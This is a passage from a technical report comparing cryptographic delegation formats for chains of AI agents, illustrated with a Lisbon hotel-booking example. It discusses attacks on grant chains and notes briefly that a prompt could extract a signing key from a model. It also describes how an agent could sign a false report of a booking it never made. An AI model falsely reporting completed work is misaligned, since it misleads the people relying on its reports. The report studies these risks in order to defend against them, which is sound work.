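The current UCAN specifications, as Zagidulin and Caballero describe them, use a compact binary format and link grants by hash. Each grant adds its own length and perhaps a short hash, so the total grows linearly with the length of the chain. Prakash objects that UCAN nests tokens inside one another, which makes them grow quadratically. This objection fits early versions of UCAN, which used the JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for signed fields, and placed each earlier token inside the next.

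"Quadratic" is not quite right for the nested version either. JWTs use an encoding that makes data a third longer, and a nested token goes through it again at every level. If each grant has b bytes of its own, the size of a token that contains n grants is roughly:

Sₙ = (4/3)(b + Sₙ₋₁) = 4b((4/3)ⁿ − 1)

| Grants in the chain | Nested tokens | Separate tokens, each encoded once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1b | 2.7b |
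| 4 | 8.6b | 5.3b |
| 10 | 67b | 13.3b |

The growth is exponential but mild over the short chains that most agent tasks need. The growth would be quadratic if each token contained a plain copy of all the earlier ones and somebody stored every token in the chain, for a total of b(1 + 2 + … + n) = bn(n + 1)/2.

Another of Prakash's criticisms also seems to apply to older versions of UCAN. The paper calls UCAN permissions flat strings that cannot state conditions, but the current specifications define a syntax for conditions on a request's arguments. A builder should not rule out UCAN because of either criticism, but should check which version a software library supports.

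### Biscuit

Biscuit, an open-source token format, keeps the macaroon's single growing token but uses key pairs instead of a shared secret. The issuer signs the first block with the root private key. That block contains the permission and a newly generated public key. The issuer sends the matching private key with the token.

To add a limit, the holder writes a new block containing a new public key and signs it with the private key it received. It then passes on the extended token with only the private key that matches the new public key. The booking agent receives the key for adding a third block, but not the key it would need to drop the second block and present the first alone. The platform needs only the root public key to check the token, because each block contains the key for checking the next. A holder can also seal the token by replacing the private key with a final signature, so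 that nobody can add another block.

Ana could issue a Biscuit from her own device, and a partner could check it without being able to forge one. But an ordinary Biscuit is a bearer token. Its temporary keys also do not identify the parties, so a block alone does not show whether the planner wrote it.

In the multi-agent mode of Prakash's protocol, AIP, each new Biscuit block adds the missing names of the delegator and delegatee and records the purpose of the hand-over. Each delegation block added 340 to 380 bytes in Prakash's measurements, so four hand-overs would add about 1.4 to 1.5 kilobytes.

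A Biscuit verifier also needs software for Datalog, the logic language in which the blocks state their conditions. *Agent Delegation Chain* lists this as a drawback of Biscuit, along with a binary encoding that is not an IETF standard. The draft instead builds its chain from signature formats that OAuth services already use. These objections matter most to a company with existing OAuth software. A team starting from scratch could use one of the Biscuit libraries for Rust, Go, Java and Python.

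### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) defines the token format for the mixed design described earlier. Revision 01, from June 2026, is an individual draft that expires on 17 December unless Niyikiza renews it. Each token is a JWT with five fields that show its position in the chain.

| Field | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
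| `cnf` | The holder's public key | Shows who may use the token or derive another from it |
| `iss` | The issuer; in later tokens, a hash of the signing key | Must match the holder's key in the parent token |
| `par_hash` | A hash of the parent's signed text; absent from the first token | Ties the token to one particular parent |
| `del_depth` | 0 in the first token, then one more at each step | Shows the token's place in the chain |
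| `del_max_depth` | The highest depth allowed | Caps the chain's length; later holders may lower it but not raise it |

The format uses one kind of token for both delegating and acting. A token's role depends on its position in the chain, and the verifier applies the last token's permissions to the request. The holder of that token also signs a fresh proof that names the token, the tool and the exact arguments. Prakash argues that JWTs are poorly suited to delegation because nobody can change one after signing, and a new one breaks the chain. Niyikiza's design avoids this problem by keeping the old token and linking a new one to it with a signature and a hash.

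The parent hash protects against a substitution that signature checks alone would not detect. Suppose Ana gives the planner's key two similar Lisbon grants, one for a sales trip and one for a research trip. The planner derives the booking agent's grant from the sales one. If grants were linked only by keys, someone could present the booking agent's grant under the research one, and every signature would still match. The room would cost no more, but the platform would record it under the wrong trip. If Ana withdrew the sales grant, the booking agent's grant would still work under the research one.

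This precision makes renewal harder. If Ana signs a new version of her grant with a later expiry time, its hash changes and the planner must reissue every grant derived from it. An SPKI certificate would still work if its parent were renewed with the same keys. Parent hashes therefore suit short tasks, while links by key are more convenient for standing permissions.

A depth cap does not stop all delegation. A booking agent that may not derive another token can still relay another agent's requests or share its own private key. Zagidulin and Caballero do not count the lack of a "do not delegate" rule as a fault, since such a rule only hides delegation. Niyikiza warns that too low a cap encourages agents to reuse broad tokens instead of deriving narrow ones, and advises leaving some margin.

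A mailing-list reviewer, Neil, raised the further problem that parent tokens stay valid after an agent derives a narrower one. If the booking agent sent the hotel platform only Ana's original grant, the platform would refuse it, because the booking agent cannot sign with the planner's key. Sending the grant back to the planner is more dangerous, because the planner holds that key. If it treated the returned grant as permission for a new instruction, it could spend 900 euros for an agent allowed to spend only 400. Because the draft does not define how agents send chains to one another, a builder should make each agent require a fresh signature, made with the last key in the chain presented, from whoever hands it work.

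### The two Lisbon grants in full

Here is Ana's grant to the planner in Niyikiza's format, with capital letters in place of long keys and hashes. Ana signs it at 09:00 UTC on 1 February 2027, and it expires two hours later.

```json
{
  "jti": "grant-1",
  "iss": "urn:example:ana",
  "iat": 1801472400,
  "exp": 1801479600,
  "del_depth": 0,
  "del_max_depth": 2,
  "cnf": {"jwk": {"kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "x": "PLANNER_KEY"}},
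  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
    "tools": {
      "search": {
        "city": {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "Lisbon"},
        "check_in": {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "2027-03-03"},
        "check_out": {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "2027-03-06"}
      },
      "book": {
        "kind": {"constraint_type": "wildcard"},
        "city": {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "Lisbon"},
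        "check_in": {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "2027-03-03"},
        "check_out": {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "2027-03-06"},
        "price_eur": {"constraint_type": "range", "min": 0, "max": 900}
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

Twenty minutes later, the planner signs the second grant, which lasts 30 minutes.

```json
{
  "jti": "grant-2",
  "iss": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:jwk-thumbprint:sha-256:PLANNER_KEY_HASH",
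  "iat": 1801473600,
  "exp": 1801475400,
  "del_depth": 1,
  "del_max_depth": 2,
  "par_hash": "HASH_OF_GRANT_1",
  "cnf": {"jwk": {"kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "x": "BOOKING_AGENT_KEY"}},
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
    "tools": {
      "book": {
        "kind": {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "hotel"},
        "city": {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "Lisbon"},
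        "check_in": {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "2027-03-03"},
        "check_out": {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "2027-03-06"},
        "price_eur": {"constraint_type": "range", "min": 0, "max": 400}
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The second grant drops the search tool, restricts bookings to hotels and lowers the price limit. It still lists every argument that Ana's grant listed for `book`. Once a grant constrains any argument of a tool, the verifier rejects arguments the grant doesn't list, and later grants must list the same arguments. Ana therefore includes `kind` with a wildcard so that the planner can narrow it to hotels.

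If the booking agent changes 400 to 900, the platform rejects the grant because the planner's signature no longer matches the text. If the planner itself writes 1,200, every signature and hash is valid, and the platform catches the error only by comparing 1,200 with Ana's 900.

The translation loses some of what Ana wanted. Her 900-euro limit covered the whole trip, but a `range` constraint applies to each booking separately, so a running total has to be kept outside the grant. Ben's approval is also missing, because the draft leaves approvals to extensions. Adding a top-level field such as `needs_approval` would not help, since verifiers must ignore top-level fields they do not recognise.

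Ana's part also differs from the draft's standard procedure, in which an authorisation server issues the first token. Here her device signs it, and the platform trusts her key directly. The checks on the chain are the same, but the draft leaves this way of issuing the first token to other specifications.

### Delegated SD-JWT

A chain can have sound links without a rule that permissions must narrow. *Delegate SD-JWT* (Oliver, 2026) proposes such a chain for selective disclosure JWTs (SD-JWTs). The issuer of an SD-JWT signs hashes of separate facts, and the holder reveals only the facts a verifier needs. The holder can also prove possession by signing a statement with a key named in the credential. Oliver's draft turns that statement into a new SD-JWT, which can name the next holder's key.

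Each new hop contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove a hop from the middle or attach it to a different credential. The delegator can choose what the hash covers. Later holders must pass on all the revealed facts if the hash includes them, but can hide some if it covers only the signed part.

This format offers privacy that the other methods lack. A delegator can sign several alternative permissions at once, and the agent reveals exactly one. In Oliver's example, a purchasing agent proves to one merchant that it may buy there without revealing which other merchants could have filled the order. Signing the alternatives together also helps when each signature requires a person to tap a phone or security key.

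The draft does not, however, compare the contents of one hop with the next, so it does not keep a delegatee within the delegator's limits. Ana could authorise the planner to spend 900 euros, the planner could authorise the booking agent to spend 5,000, and every signature and hash would still pass. The verification procedure then passes the list of permissions to the application, which has to detect the problem itself. Zagidulin and Caballero therefore mark the format "no" for attenuation. A payment system could add this comparison in a profile, a further specification with stricter rules.

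Their evaluation overstates the format's proof of possession. They describe the format as binding a key at every hop, but Oliver makes the key optional in the last hop. If the planner leaves the key out, nothing ties the final permission to a key held by the booking agent.

The draft also needs more editing before anyone relies on it. Its format description labels a continuing hop `kb+sd-jwt+kb`, but its verification steps check for `kb-sd-jwt+kb`. A verifier that followed those steps literally would reject correctly formatted tokens. Revision 00, dated April 2026, expired on 23 October.

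### The methods compared

All of these methods let a holder extend the chain without a server. They differ in what the verifier needs and whether a stolen copy is useful.

| Method | What the verifier must hold | Could the verifier forge grants? | Offline extension | How the chain arrives | Growth with depth | Proof of possession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroons | The secret key K | Yes | Yes, once a holder of K has issued the first | Carried in one token | Linear; the text of each constraint | Not by default |
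| SPKI | The root public key | No | Yes, if the previous grant allows it | Usually carried | Linear | Yes |
| zCaps | The root public key | No | Yes | Carried in full | Linear | Yes |
| UCAN | The root public key and the earlier grants | No | Yes | Carried, or fetched by hash | Linear | Yes |
| Biscuit | The root public key | No | Yes, until a holder seals it | Carried in one token | Linear; 340 to 380 bytes per delegation block in AIP | Not by default |
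| Attenuating Authorization Tokens | The root public key | No | Yes, up to the depth cap | Carried | Linear; usually 1 to 4 kilobytes per token | Yes |
| Delegated SD-JWT | The credential issuer's public key | No | Yes, if the last hop names a key | Carried | Linear | Optional in the last hop |

Even with linear growth, a chain can become too large for a request header. Niyikiza notes that common web servers reject request headers above 4 to 8 kilobytes, and a chain of only two tokens can reach that size. The draft recommends sending the chain in the request body instead. UCAN can keep requests small by leaving earlier grants in a store, but then the verifier depends on that store.

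### Matching a method to the setting

Macaroons suit a single organisation that runs both the agents and the resources and wants a lightweight scheme. The organisation's verifiers can share K without giving an outsider the power to forge permissions. If partners later need to check tokens, Biscuit is a natural next step because it keeps the single compact token and removes the shared secret. With either scheme, the builder should add proof of possession before letting a language model handle the tokens.

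For chains that cross organisations, zCaps suit a resource that must authorise each request using only what the request contains. UCAN suits systems that already store and exchange data by hash. It also defines how to combine permissions over several resources, whereas each zCap covers one. Zagidulin and Caballero think the choice between these formats depends mostly on which surrounding software a deployment already uses. SPKI is still useful mainly as a clear model for the others.

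Attenuating Authorization Tokens suit companies whose services already handle JWTs and whose agents call tools with well-defined arguments. The format is likely to change, because *Agent Delegation Chain* proposes a similar design that is meant to converge with it. Delegated SD-JWT is worth considering where people already keep SD-JWT credentials in digital wallets, but only with a profile that forbids later grants from widening permissions.

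A poor match usually shows up in testing or in the first attempt to work with a partner.

| What the builder sees | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A second organisation needs the secret key before it can check a token | Macaroons have outgrown a single trusted service | Move to public-key signatures, or let the issuer check each token |
| Requests fail with HTTP error 431 when another agent joins the chain | The chain is too large for a request header | Send it in the request body, or use a more compact format |
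| Valid requests fail only when a store or registry is down | The verifier has to fetch earlier grants | Carry the full chain, or keep local copies |
| A test grant for 5,000 euros works beneath a 900-euro limit | The verifier checks links but not narrowing | Compare each grant with its parent |
| A grant made for one trip works beneath another trip's grant | The link depends only on keys | Add a hash of the parent grant |
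| A copied token works from another machine | The token does not require proof of possession | Name a holder key and require a fresh signature |

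## Choosing root keys, identifying agents and recording responsibility

The Lisbon chain is only as trustworthy as the root key at its start, so the hotel platform needs a good reason to accept Ana's key for her firm's account. If a booking goes wrong, somebody also has to work out which people and companies were responsible for the other keys.

### How a verifier comes to trust a root key

The simplest method is registration. An administrator at Ana's firm logs in to the platform and uploads Ana's public key, and Ana signs a random challenge to show that she holds the private key. The platform can then recognise her grants without outside help. Registration is only as secure as the login, because someone who breaks into the administrator's account can add a root key and issue valid grants from it. Adding a root key therefore deserves as much protection as making a large payment.

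The platform must also tie each root key to a particular resource. A zCap verifier does this by looking up the resource's owner in its own records. Zagidulin and Caballero note that software for verifiable credentials usually checks only whether the issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. If the hotel platform kept one such list for all its corporate customers, any customer could sign a grant for any other customer's account.

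The platform can record a domain name instead of a key. In AIP, the agent identity protocol that Prakash proposes, an identifier beginning `aip:web` contains a domain and a path. The verifier uses them to fetch an identity document, which lists the current public keys. The firm can then change its keys without telling the platform, but anyone who gains control of the domain also gains control of the account.

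A decentralised identifier (DID) follows a format from the World Wide Web Consortium. Its second part names the method software uses to find the identifier's key. With `did:web`, the software fetches a document from a web domain, and with `did:key`, it reads the key from the identifier itself. An identifier that contains its own key is self-certifying, because no outside party has to confirm which key belongs to it.

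| What the platform records | What it needs to find the key | How the owner changes the key | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key, or a self-certifying identifier such as `did:key` | Nothing else | Registers a new one | A break-in at the account that registers keys |
| A domain-based identifier such as `aip:web` or `did:web` | The web server or a recent copy of the document | Edits the published document | A hijacked or lapsed domain |
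| A DID recorded on a blockchain | A service that reads the blockchain | Records the change there | Delay or failure of that service |

### Do DIDs require a blockchain?

A verifier can read a `did:key` identifier without a blockchain or a network connection. It removes the prefix, decodes the remaining characters and reads a short code for the key type, and the rest is the public key. `did:key` is therefore a counterexample to Prakash's objection that DIDs introduce a dependence on blockchains, which Prakash also criticises UCAN for inheriting. AIP's own `aip:key` identifiers work in the same way as `did:key`.

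Elsewhere the paper claims more narrowly that most DID methods rely on a blockchain. Even if that is right, a builder can choose a method that doesn't. The objection does apply to a verifier that accepts every DID method, since it would need software for many ledgers. A hotel platform could accept `did:key` for agents and `did:web` for companies, and refuse the rest.

Prakash's stronger objection to DIDs is that a self-certifying identifier gives a verifier no reason to trust its holder. A valid signature proves only control of a key, and a fraudster can create thousands of keys in seconds. The same is true of `aip:key` and every other public key. The platform accepts the booking agent's key only because the chain connects it to Ana's. It doesn't need to check the agent's reputation, which doesn't increase the 400 euros the agent may spend.

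### Domain hijacking

An AIP identity document is signed with the agent's own key. According to Prakash, this lets a verifier detect a forged document even if an attacker has taken over the domain, unless the attacker also has the agent's private key. That holds only if the verifier already knows the agent's real public key. Otherwise, the attacker can generate a new key pair, list the new public key in the document and sign it with the matching private key. The signature is then valid, so a first-time verifier cannot detect the substitution.

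The platform can protect itself by keeping the last key it accepted and requiring that key to sign any replacement. If the old key is lost, a person at the platform should confirm the change with the firm through another channel, such as a phone number already on file. This makes domain-based identity somewhat less convenient, but a company account's root key should change rarely enough that a phone call is tolerable.

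### Short-lived keys and key rotation

Agents lower in the chain can use keys that last only for one task. In AIP, an orchestrating agent that starts a helper generates a key pair for it, gives it an `aip:key` identifier and adds a grant that typically expires within minutes. Nobody has to register the helper. If someone steals the booking agent's key in the Lisbon case, the thief can use it for at most 30 minutes and spend at most 400 euros.

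If the planner generates a key pair and sends both keys to the booking agent, the planner can sign requests in the booking agent's name, and an auditor cannot tell which of them acted. That may be acceptable when one company runs both agents. If different companies run them, the booking agent should generate its own pair and send only the public key.

Long-lived keys need rotation, meaning planned replacement. A self-certifying identifier changes when its key is replaced. An AIP identity document can list the old and new keys with overlapping validity periods, so that nothing stops working during the change. The overlap should last until the last grant signed with the old key expires. Two hours is enough for Ana's two-hour grants, but a one-year grant would keep the old key in use for a year unless Ana signed the grant again with the new key.

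A stolen key should be withdrawn immediately, with no overlap, as a later section covers. The verifier can't preserve the legitimate grants by accepting everything dated before the theft, because the thief can backdate new ones.

AAuth tokens refer to a stable agent identifier and are bound to whichever key the agent is using at the time. An agent therefore keeps its history when it rotates keys, but Zagidulin and Caballero point out that this raises the question of how to treat a delegation made before the rotation and used after it. One-off keys mostly avoid the problem because the grant expires before any rotation.

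### Keeping signing keys outside the language model

Zagidulin and Caballero want a separate, more predictable component, the signer, to hold the key, because a prompt may extract even a short-lived key from a model. The model proposes a booking, and the signer compares it with the grant, signs the request and returns only the result.

This stops an attacker from copying the key and using it elsewhere. A tricked model could still propose a bad booking within the 400-euro limit, and the signer would sign it. But the signer can refuse requests outside the grant, limit how many it signs per minute and keep a log that the model can't edit.

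KYA-OS falls short of this by default because the agent's own process holds its secret key, though a separate proxy or secure hardware is optional. Keeping the key out of the prompt is not enough if the agent can read files or run commands on the same machine. zCaps and UCAN leave the builder to decide how keys are held.

With zCaps, Ana can also use separate keys for issuing grants and making requests. She can keep the first on her own device and give an automated signer only the second, so a thief who stole the second key could not use it to issue new grants. A plain `did:key` has only one signing key, so using two requires a published document or separate entries at the platform.

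### Changing the signature algorithm

Many of these systems use Ed25519, a signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge its signatures, so the US standards agency NIST has standardised post-quantum algorithms based on different mathematics. AIP's first version supports only Ed25519, so its users would need a new version of the protocol to switch algorithms.

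The change has to happen in order:

1. Verifiers install software that accepts the new algorithm.
2. Principals generate new root keys and register them. If the old algorithm is already in doubt, a signature from the old key should not be enough to approve the new one.
3. Delegators and agents move to new keys and sign new grants.
4. Verifiers stop accepting the old algorithm, for every grant and for the request itself.

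The protection depends on the last step. If the platform accepted a post-quantum signature from Ana but still accepted Ed25519 from the planner, an attacker who could forge Ed25519 signatures could add a false second grant beneath Ana's real one. During the transition, delegators can sign with both algorithms. A verifier that requires both signatures is safe from forgery as long as at least one of the algorithms remains unbroken.

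Size is the main practical cost. An Ed25519 public key takes 32 bytes and a signature 64. For ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, the figures are 1,312 and 2,420. Each grant in the Lisbon chain contains one holder's key and one signature, and the request adds another signature:

- Ed25519: 2 × (32 + 64) + 64 = 256 bytes
- ML-DSA-44: 2 × (1,312 + 2,420) + 2,420 = 9,884 bytes

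The second total exceeds the usual limit for a request header even without the permissions. A `did:key` would grow from about 50 characters to about 1,800.

This work became more pressing in December 2026. In a joint statement on the 5th, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

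The statement names no algorithm, and according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), it leaves open whether elliptic-curve mathematics is affected. It is therefore not evidence that anyone can forge Ed25519 signatures today. But it recommends replacing the family of methods that includes Ed25519, so a builder should not start a new system that can use nothing else. Builders should move root keys to a replacement first, because these keys last for years and everything below depends on them.

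An algorithm labelled "post-quantum" is not necessarily a safe replacement. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model in July, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. The attack is a reason to prefer finished standards to newer candidates, and to use formats that allow the algorithm to be changed again.

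Signatures matter even after a grant expires. Nobody can use a grant that expired in 2027 to buy anything in 2035, but by then the signature algorithm might be broken, and a forger could produce a false "2027" grant and blame Ana for it. Anyone who keeps chains as evidence should have an independent party timestamp them, or sign the archive again with a newer algorithm, before the old algorithm is broken.

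### Tracing an action to a legal person

Responsibility must be traceable to a person or organisation even after the agents have shut down. Bucci, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, observes that helper agents often shut down without leaving a record of the authority under which they acted. An auditor investigating the Lisbon booking six months later may find two public keys but no running software associated with either.

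The auditor can still follow the chain hop by hop. The platform's records connect the root key to Ana's firm. The firm's records show which company supplied the planner's key, and that company's records show who supplied the booking agent's. Each delegator vouches only for the party it dealt with directly, so the companies need no shared directory. Zagidulin and Caballero regard this as a workable alternative to a standard identity system.

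The trail breaks if even one record is missing, which could happen if the planner's company went out of business or never noted whose key it was signing for. Bucci mentions a default borrowed from human organisations, under which you are responsible for what your delegate does unless you can assign that responsibility to someone else. Writing that rule into contracts would give every company in the chain a reason to keep its records.

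KYA-OS ties the root of each chain to a named party. Each agent or service has an Entity Card, an identity document that classifies it as an agent, person, organisation or service. The card also names a Responsible Party, but the verifier works this out independently from the issuer of the first credential in the chain. Reputation and identity checks then apply to that party, not to an agent's temporary key.

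The protocol defines the Responsible Party inconsistently, as Zagidulin and Caballero point out. It describes the party as the person or organisation accountable for the agent, but in its consent procedure the resource's own authorisation service issues the first credential after the user agrees. In the Lisbon trip, that procedure could make the hotel platform the Responsible Party for a booking that Ana's agents made. A builder should settle by contract which party the root identifies, and test that the software reports the same one.

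A hotel can use the name at the root to quickly find out whom to contact about an unpaid bill. Hop-by-hop records remain useful even with KYA-OS, because the name does not show whether the planner or the booking agent caused the problem.

### Completion records and false reports

A chain shows what an agent was allowed to do, and AIP adds an optional record of what it did. When a task ends, the agent can append a signed completion block with its status, its cost and a hash of the result. The specification provides for three levels of assurance:

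- **Self-reported:** the agent signs its own account. This is the default.
- **Counter-signed:** the delegator checks the result and signs as well.
- **Third-party attested:** an outside reviewer or audit service signs.

A self-report can be false even when its signature is valid. Suppose the booking agent signs a block stating that it booked a room for 360 euros, but it booked nothing. The signature proves that the agent made the statement, and the hash proves that nobody has since changed the file it describes, but neither proves that the agent booked a room. Prakash acknowledges this and cites his earlier work, which found that choosing agents by their self-claimed quality systematically selects the worst ones.

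AIP also requires every delegation to state a purpose. In Prakash's tests, the verifier rejected all 100 delegations with an empty purpose, whereas ordinary signed tokens allowed them. However, an agent could still fill the field with a false purpose or a single letter.

For the Lisbon booking, the hotel platform is a better source of evidence because it has a record of whether it sold a room. KYA-OS supports this kind of evidence by having the server sign a hash of each request together with a hash of its response. Ana's firm can then compare the agent's claim with the platform's signed confirmation and with its own bank statement.

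### Per-hop records in OAuth

OAuth tokens can list the agents that acted for a user in a field called `act`. Zagidulin and Caballero know of no deployment that exposes a full record of this kind. Two individual drafts from 2026 would add stronger evidence.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, object that only the authorisation server writes the `act` field and that the field omits the limits set at each hop. They propose a list of records, each giving the delegator, the delegatee and the time. A record can also refer to the user's original consent. The server must sign every record. The delegator should sign too, but a deployment that trusts the server may omit the delegator's signature.

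With both signatures, neither party can invent a delegation alone or later deny it. But the fields for scope and policy are optional, and the signatures cover them only if they are present. If both fields were absent, the planner's signature would prove that it had delegated something to the booking agent, but not what. The draft also requires looking up an agent's key, and the lookup may fail once the agent is gone.

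In *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), each server that adds a hop to the delegation chain signs a receipt for that hop. Each receipt includes a hash of the previous one. In the draft's example, a company's server signs the receipt for Alice's travel assistant, and the travel provider's server signs the receipt for a booking tool. The travel provider can't forge the company's receipt, but attackers who took over the provider's server could collect genuine receipts and put them in a new token.

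The recipient must list its trusted servers in advance and check that list before fetching any keys. Otherwise a false receipt could direct it to an attacker's server. McGuinness also warns that a receipt identifies who acted but does not prove what the earlier token allowed.

| Record | Who signs for each hop | Does it show each hop's limits? | What a compromised server could do |
|---|---|---|---|
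| OAuth's `act` field | Only the server that issued the final token | No | Rewrite the whole history |
| Liu and colleagues' records | The server and, ideally, the delegator | Optional | Invent hops that lack the delegator's signature |
| McGuinness's receipts | The server that added the hop | No | Reuse genuine older receipts |
| Signed grants, as in the Lisbon case | The delegator | Yes | Nothing, because no server signs them |

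Signed grants therefore already contain most of what an auditor wants, but someone has to keep them. A company that stays with OAuth would get closest to this by adopting Liu and colleagues' records and requiring each one to include the delegator's signature and the scope.

### What a chain reveals about its parties

The visibility that helps an auditor also reduces Ana's privacy. The booking agent learns from her grant that she can spend 900 euros, although its own limit is 400. If Ana uses the same key for every trip, booking companies can compare chains and recognise her. McGuinness raises a similar concern that old key identifiers in receipts let services track an agent across requests.

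One-off identifiers make such matching harder. The planner can use a new key for each task, and Ana can register a different root key with each platform. Their real names stay in separate records, which they disclose only to an auditor. But new keys do not hide the amounts, dates or number of hops, and a distinctive combination of these may still identify a trip. Ana could keep her 900-euro limit private by signing a separate, smaller grant for hotels.

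One-off keys also make the private records essential. If the planner's company deletes its record of who held a key, the chain still verifies but can no longer be traced to anyone.

### A check for reviewers

A reviewer can test all this by picking one past action and reconstructing who allowed it. A good choice is an ordinary booking from several months ago, made by agents that have since shut down. The reviewer should use only stored records, not the engineers' memories.

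1. **Find the request.** The platform should be able to produce the exact request, every grant, any approval and the time of its decision. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, argue that a record of the final action alone cannot show whether the action fitted the permissions behind it.
2. **Check the signatures with the keys in force that day.** Published identity documents may no longer list them, so the platform needs its own copies. A grant that has expired since then is no cause for concern.
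3. **Check that the request and the permission belong together.** Bucci describes a real system that signed them separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to valid permissions. The remedy was a single signature over both.
4. **Compare the limits.** The request should fit every grant, and no grant should exceed the one before it.
5. **Put a legal name to each key.** Starting with the root, the reviewer asks each delegator who received its grant and requests the document that shows it.
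6. **Compare the agent's report with outside evidence,** such as the hotel's invoice.

For the Lisbon booking, the result should fit in a few lines: Ana's firm allowed the trip, the planner's company passed on 400 euros of that permission, the booking company used 360, and Ben approved the payment. If the reviewer can't find the registered name of one of these companies, the missing record is the first to fix.

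## Limiting a permission to its context

A chain can have genuine keys and valid signatures and still allow far too much. If Ana's grant let the planner "make bookings" without any constraints, the planner could spend the firm's money in any city, on any date and at any hotel.

A context-limited permission is the set of requests that a grant allows under stated facts. The details that usually matter are the action, the resource, the argument values, the time, the task, the amount and the counterparty, meaning whoever is on the other side of the transaction. For a grant G:

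Allowed(G) = every combination of request and facts that meets all the constraints in G

If the parent is one grant in a chain and the child is the next, attenuation means:

Allowed(child) ⊆ Allowed(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. So if the planner's grant allows a request in given circumstances, Ana's grant must allow it in the same circumstances. There are far too many possible prices, dates and hotels to check this by listing every request, so a verifier can either evaluate the whole chain against each request it receives or compare the grants with one another.

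### Evaluating the whole chain

Macaroons and Biscuit enforce the subset rule by testing each request against every constraint in every grant. A chain of n grants then allows only what all of them allow:

Allowed(chain) = Allowed(G₁) ∩ Allowed(G₂) ∩ … ∩ Allowed(Gₙ)

A chain of grants can never allow more than any single grant in it allows, so a later grant cannot widen an earlier one. The same is true when a verifier merges SPKI certificates.

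This method places few requirements on the constraint language. Evaluation must finish and give the same answer for the same request and facts. A later grant must also be unable to change the facts that an earlier constraint reads. If the planner could add "the price is 0 euros" to the data used to check Ana's limit, it would defeat the limit without altering it. Biscuit prevents this by hiding facts in later blocks from the checks in earlier ones.

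The drawback is that the last grant may be misleading. An agent with a 5,000-euro grant from the planner has to read the whole chain to learn that it can spend only the 900 euros Ana allowed.

### Comparing the grants

Attenuating Authorization Tokens, zCaps and the design in *Agent Delegation Chain* compare each child grant with its parent. If every child permits no more than its parent, the last grant permits no more than any earlier one, so the verifier can test the request against the last grant alone. The holder can also read all its limits in that grant.

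The verifier has to compare each grant in the chain with the one before it. Suppose the booking agent, which may spend 400 euros, signs a 600-euro grant for a payment agent. A verifier that compared this grant only with Ana's 900-euro limit would accept it. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) therefore requires the verifier to check every link and reject the whole chain if any link widens the scope, loosens a condition or extends the expiry time.

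Comparison requires much more of the language. Niyikiza sets three requirements for any new type of constraint: the comparison must always finish, it must never accept a child wider than its parent, and every implementation must reach the same answer. The comparison may reject a narrower child if it cannot prove that the child is narrower.

These requirements are hard to meet. In the March 2026 version of the same draft, Niyikiza allowed file patterns in which an asterisk stood for any text without a slash. The comparison rule, which the draft described as sound, accepted `/data/reports/*` as narrower than `/data/*` because its fixed part was longer. But `/data/*` does not match `/data/reports/q3.pdf`, since the asterisk cannot match the slash after `reports`. The child permission therefore allowed a file that its parent did not.

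The March version also allowed conditions in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for true-or-false tests. It warned of the following trick, in which `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or":

```
Parent:  amount < 10000
Child:   (amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000
```

CEL applies "and" before "or", so the child allows any amount below 1,000,000, a hundred times the original limit. A careless comparison would still accept the child because it begins with the parent's condition. The March version guarded against this by requiring brackets around every added condition. The June version removed CEL, file patterns, regular expressions and general negation from the core set of constraints.

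Mistakes like these are dangerous because the verifier never checks the request against the parent's constraints. A safer verifier would compare the grants and then also check the request against every grant. For simple constraints this takes only a few more operations, and it would have made the file-pattern mistake harmless because the request would have failed the parent's constraints.

### The Lisbon constraints

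The planner's grant to the booking agent is a valid narrowing of Ana's.

| Part of the grant | Ana's grant | Planner's grant | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | `search` and `book` | `book` | Narrower |
| Kind of booking | Any | Hotel | Narrower |
| City and dates | Lisbon, 3 to 6 March | The same | Unchanged |
| Price of one booking | 0 to 900 euros | 0 to 400 euros | Narrower |
| Expiry on 1 February | 11:00 UTC | 09:50 UTC | Narrower |

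Now suppose most hotels in Lisbon are full, so the planner lets the booking agent choose between Lisbon and Cascais, a nearby resort. Every signature is still valid, but Ana never allowed Cascais. A verifier that compares grants rejects the chain, so the booking agent cannot book even a room in Lisbon. A verifier that evaluates the whole chain allows the Lisbon room and refuses only the one in Cascais. In both cases, the planner has to get a new grant from Ana before the agent can book in Cascais.

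Comparison also rejects some harmless grants. If the planner replaced the exact value "Lisbon" with a list containing only "Lisbon", the meaning would not change, but Niyikiza's rules would reject the chain because they do not allow a list to replace an exact value. Software that writes grants should therefore keep the parent's type of constraint unless the rules allow the change, as they do when an exact price replaces a range that contains it.

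### The closed-world rule

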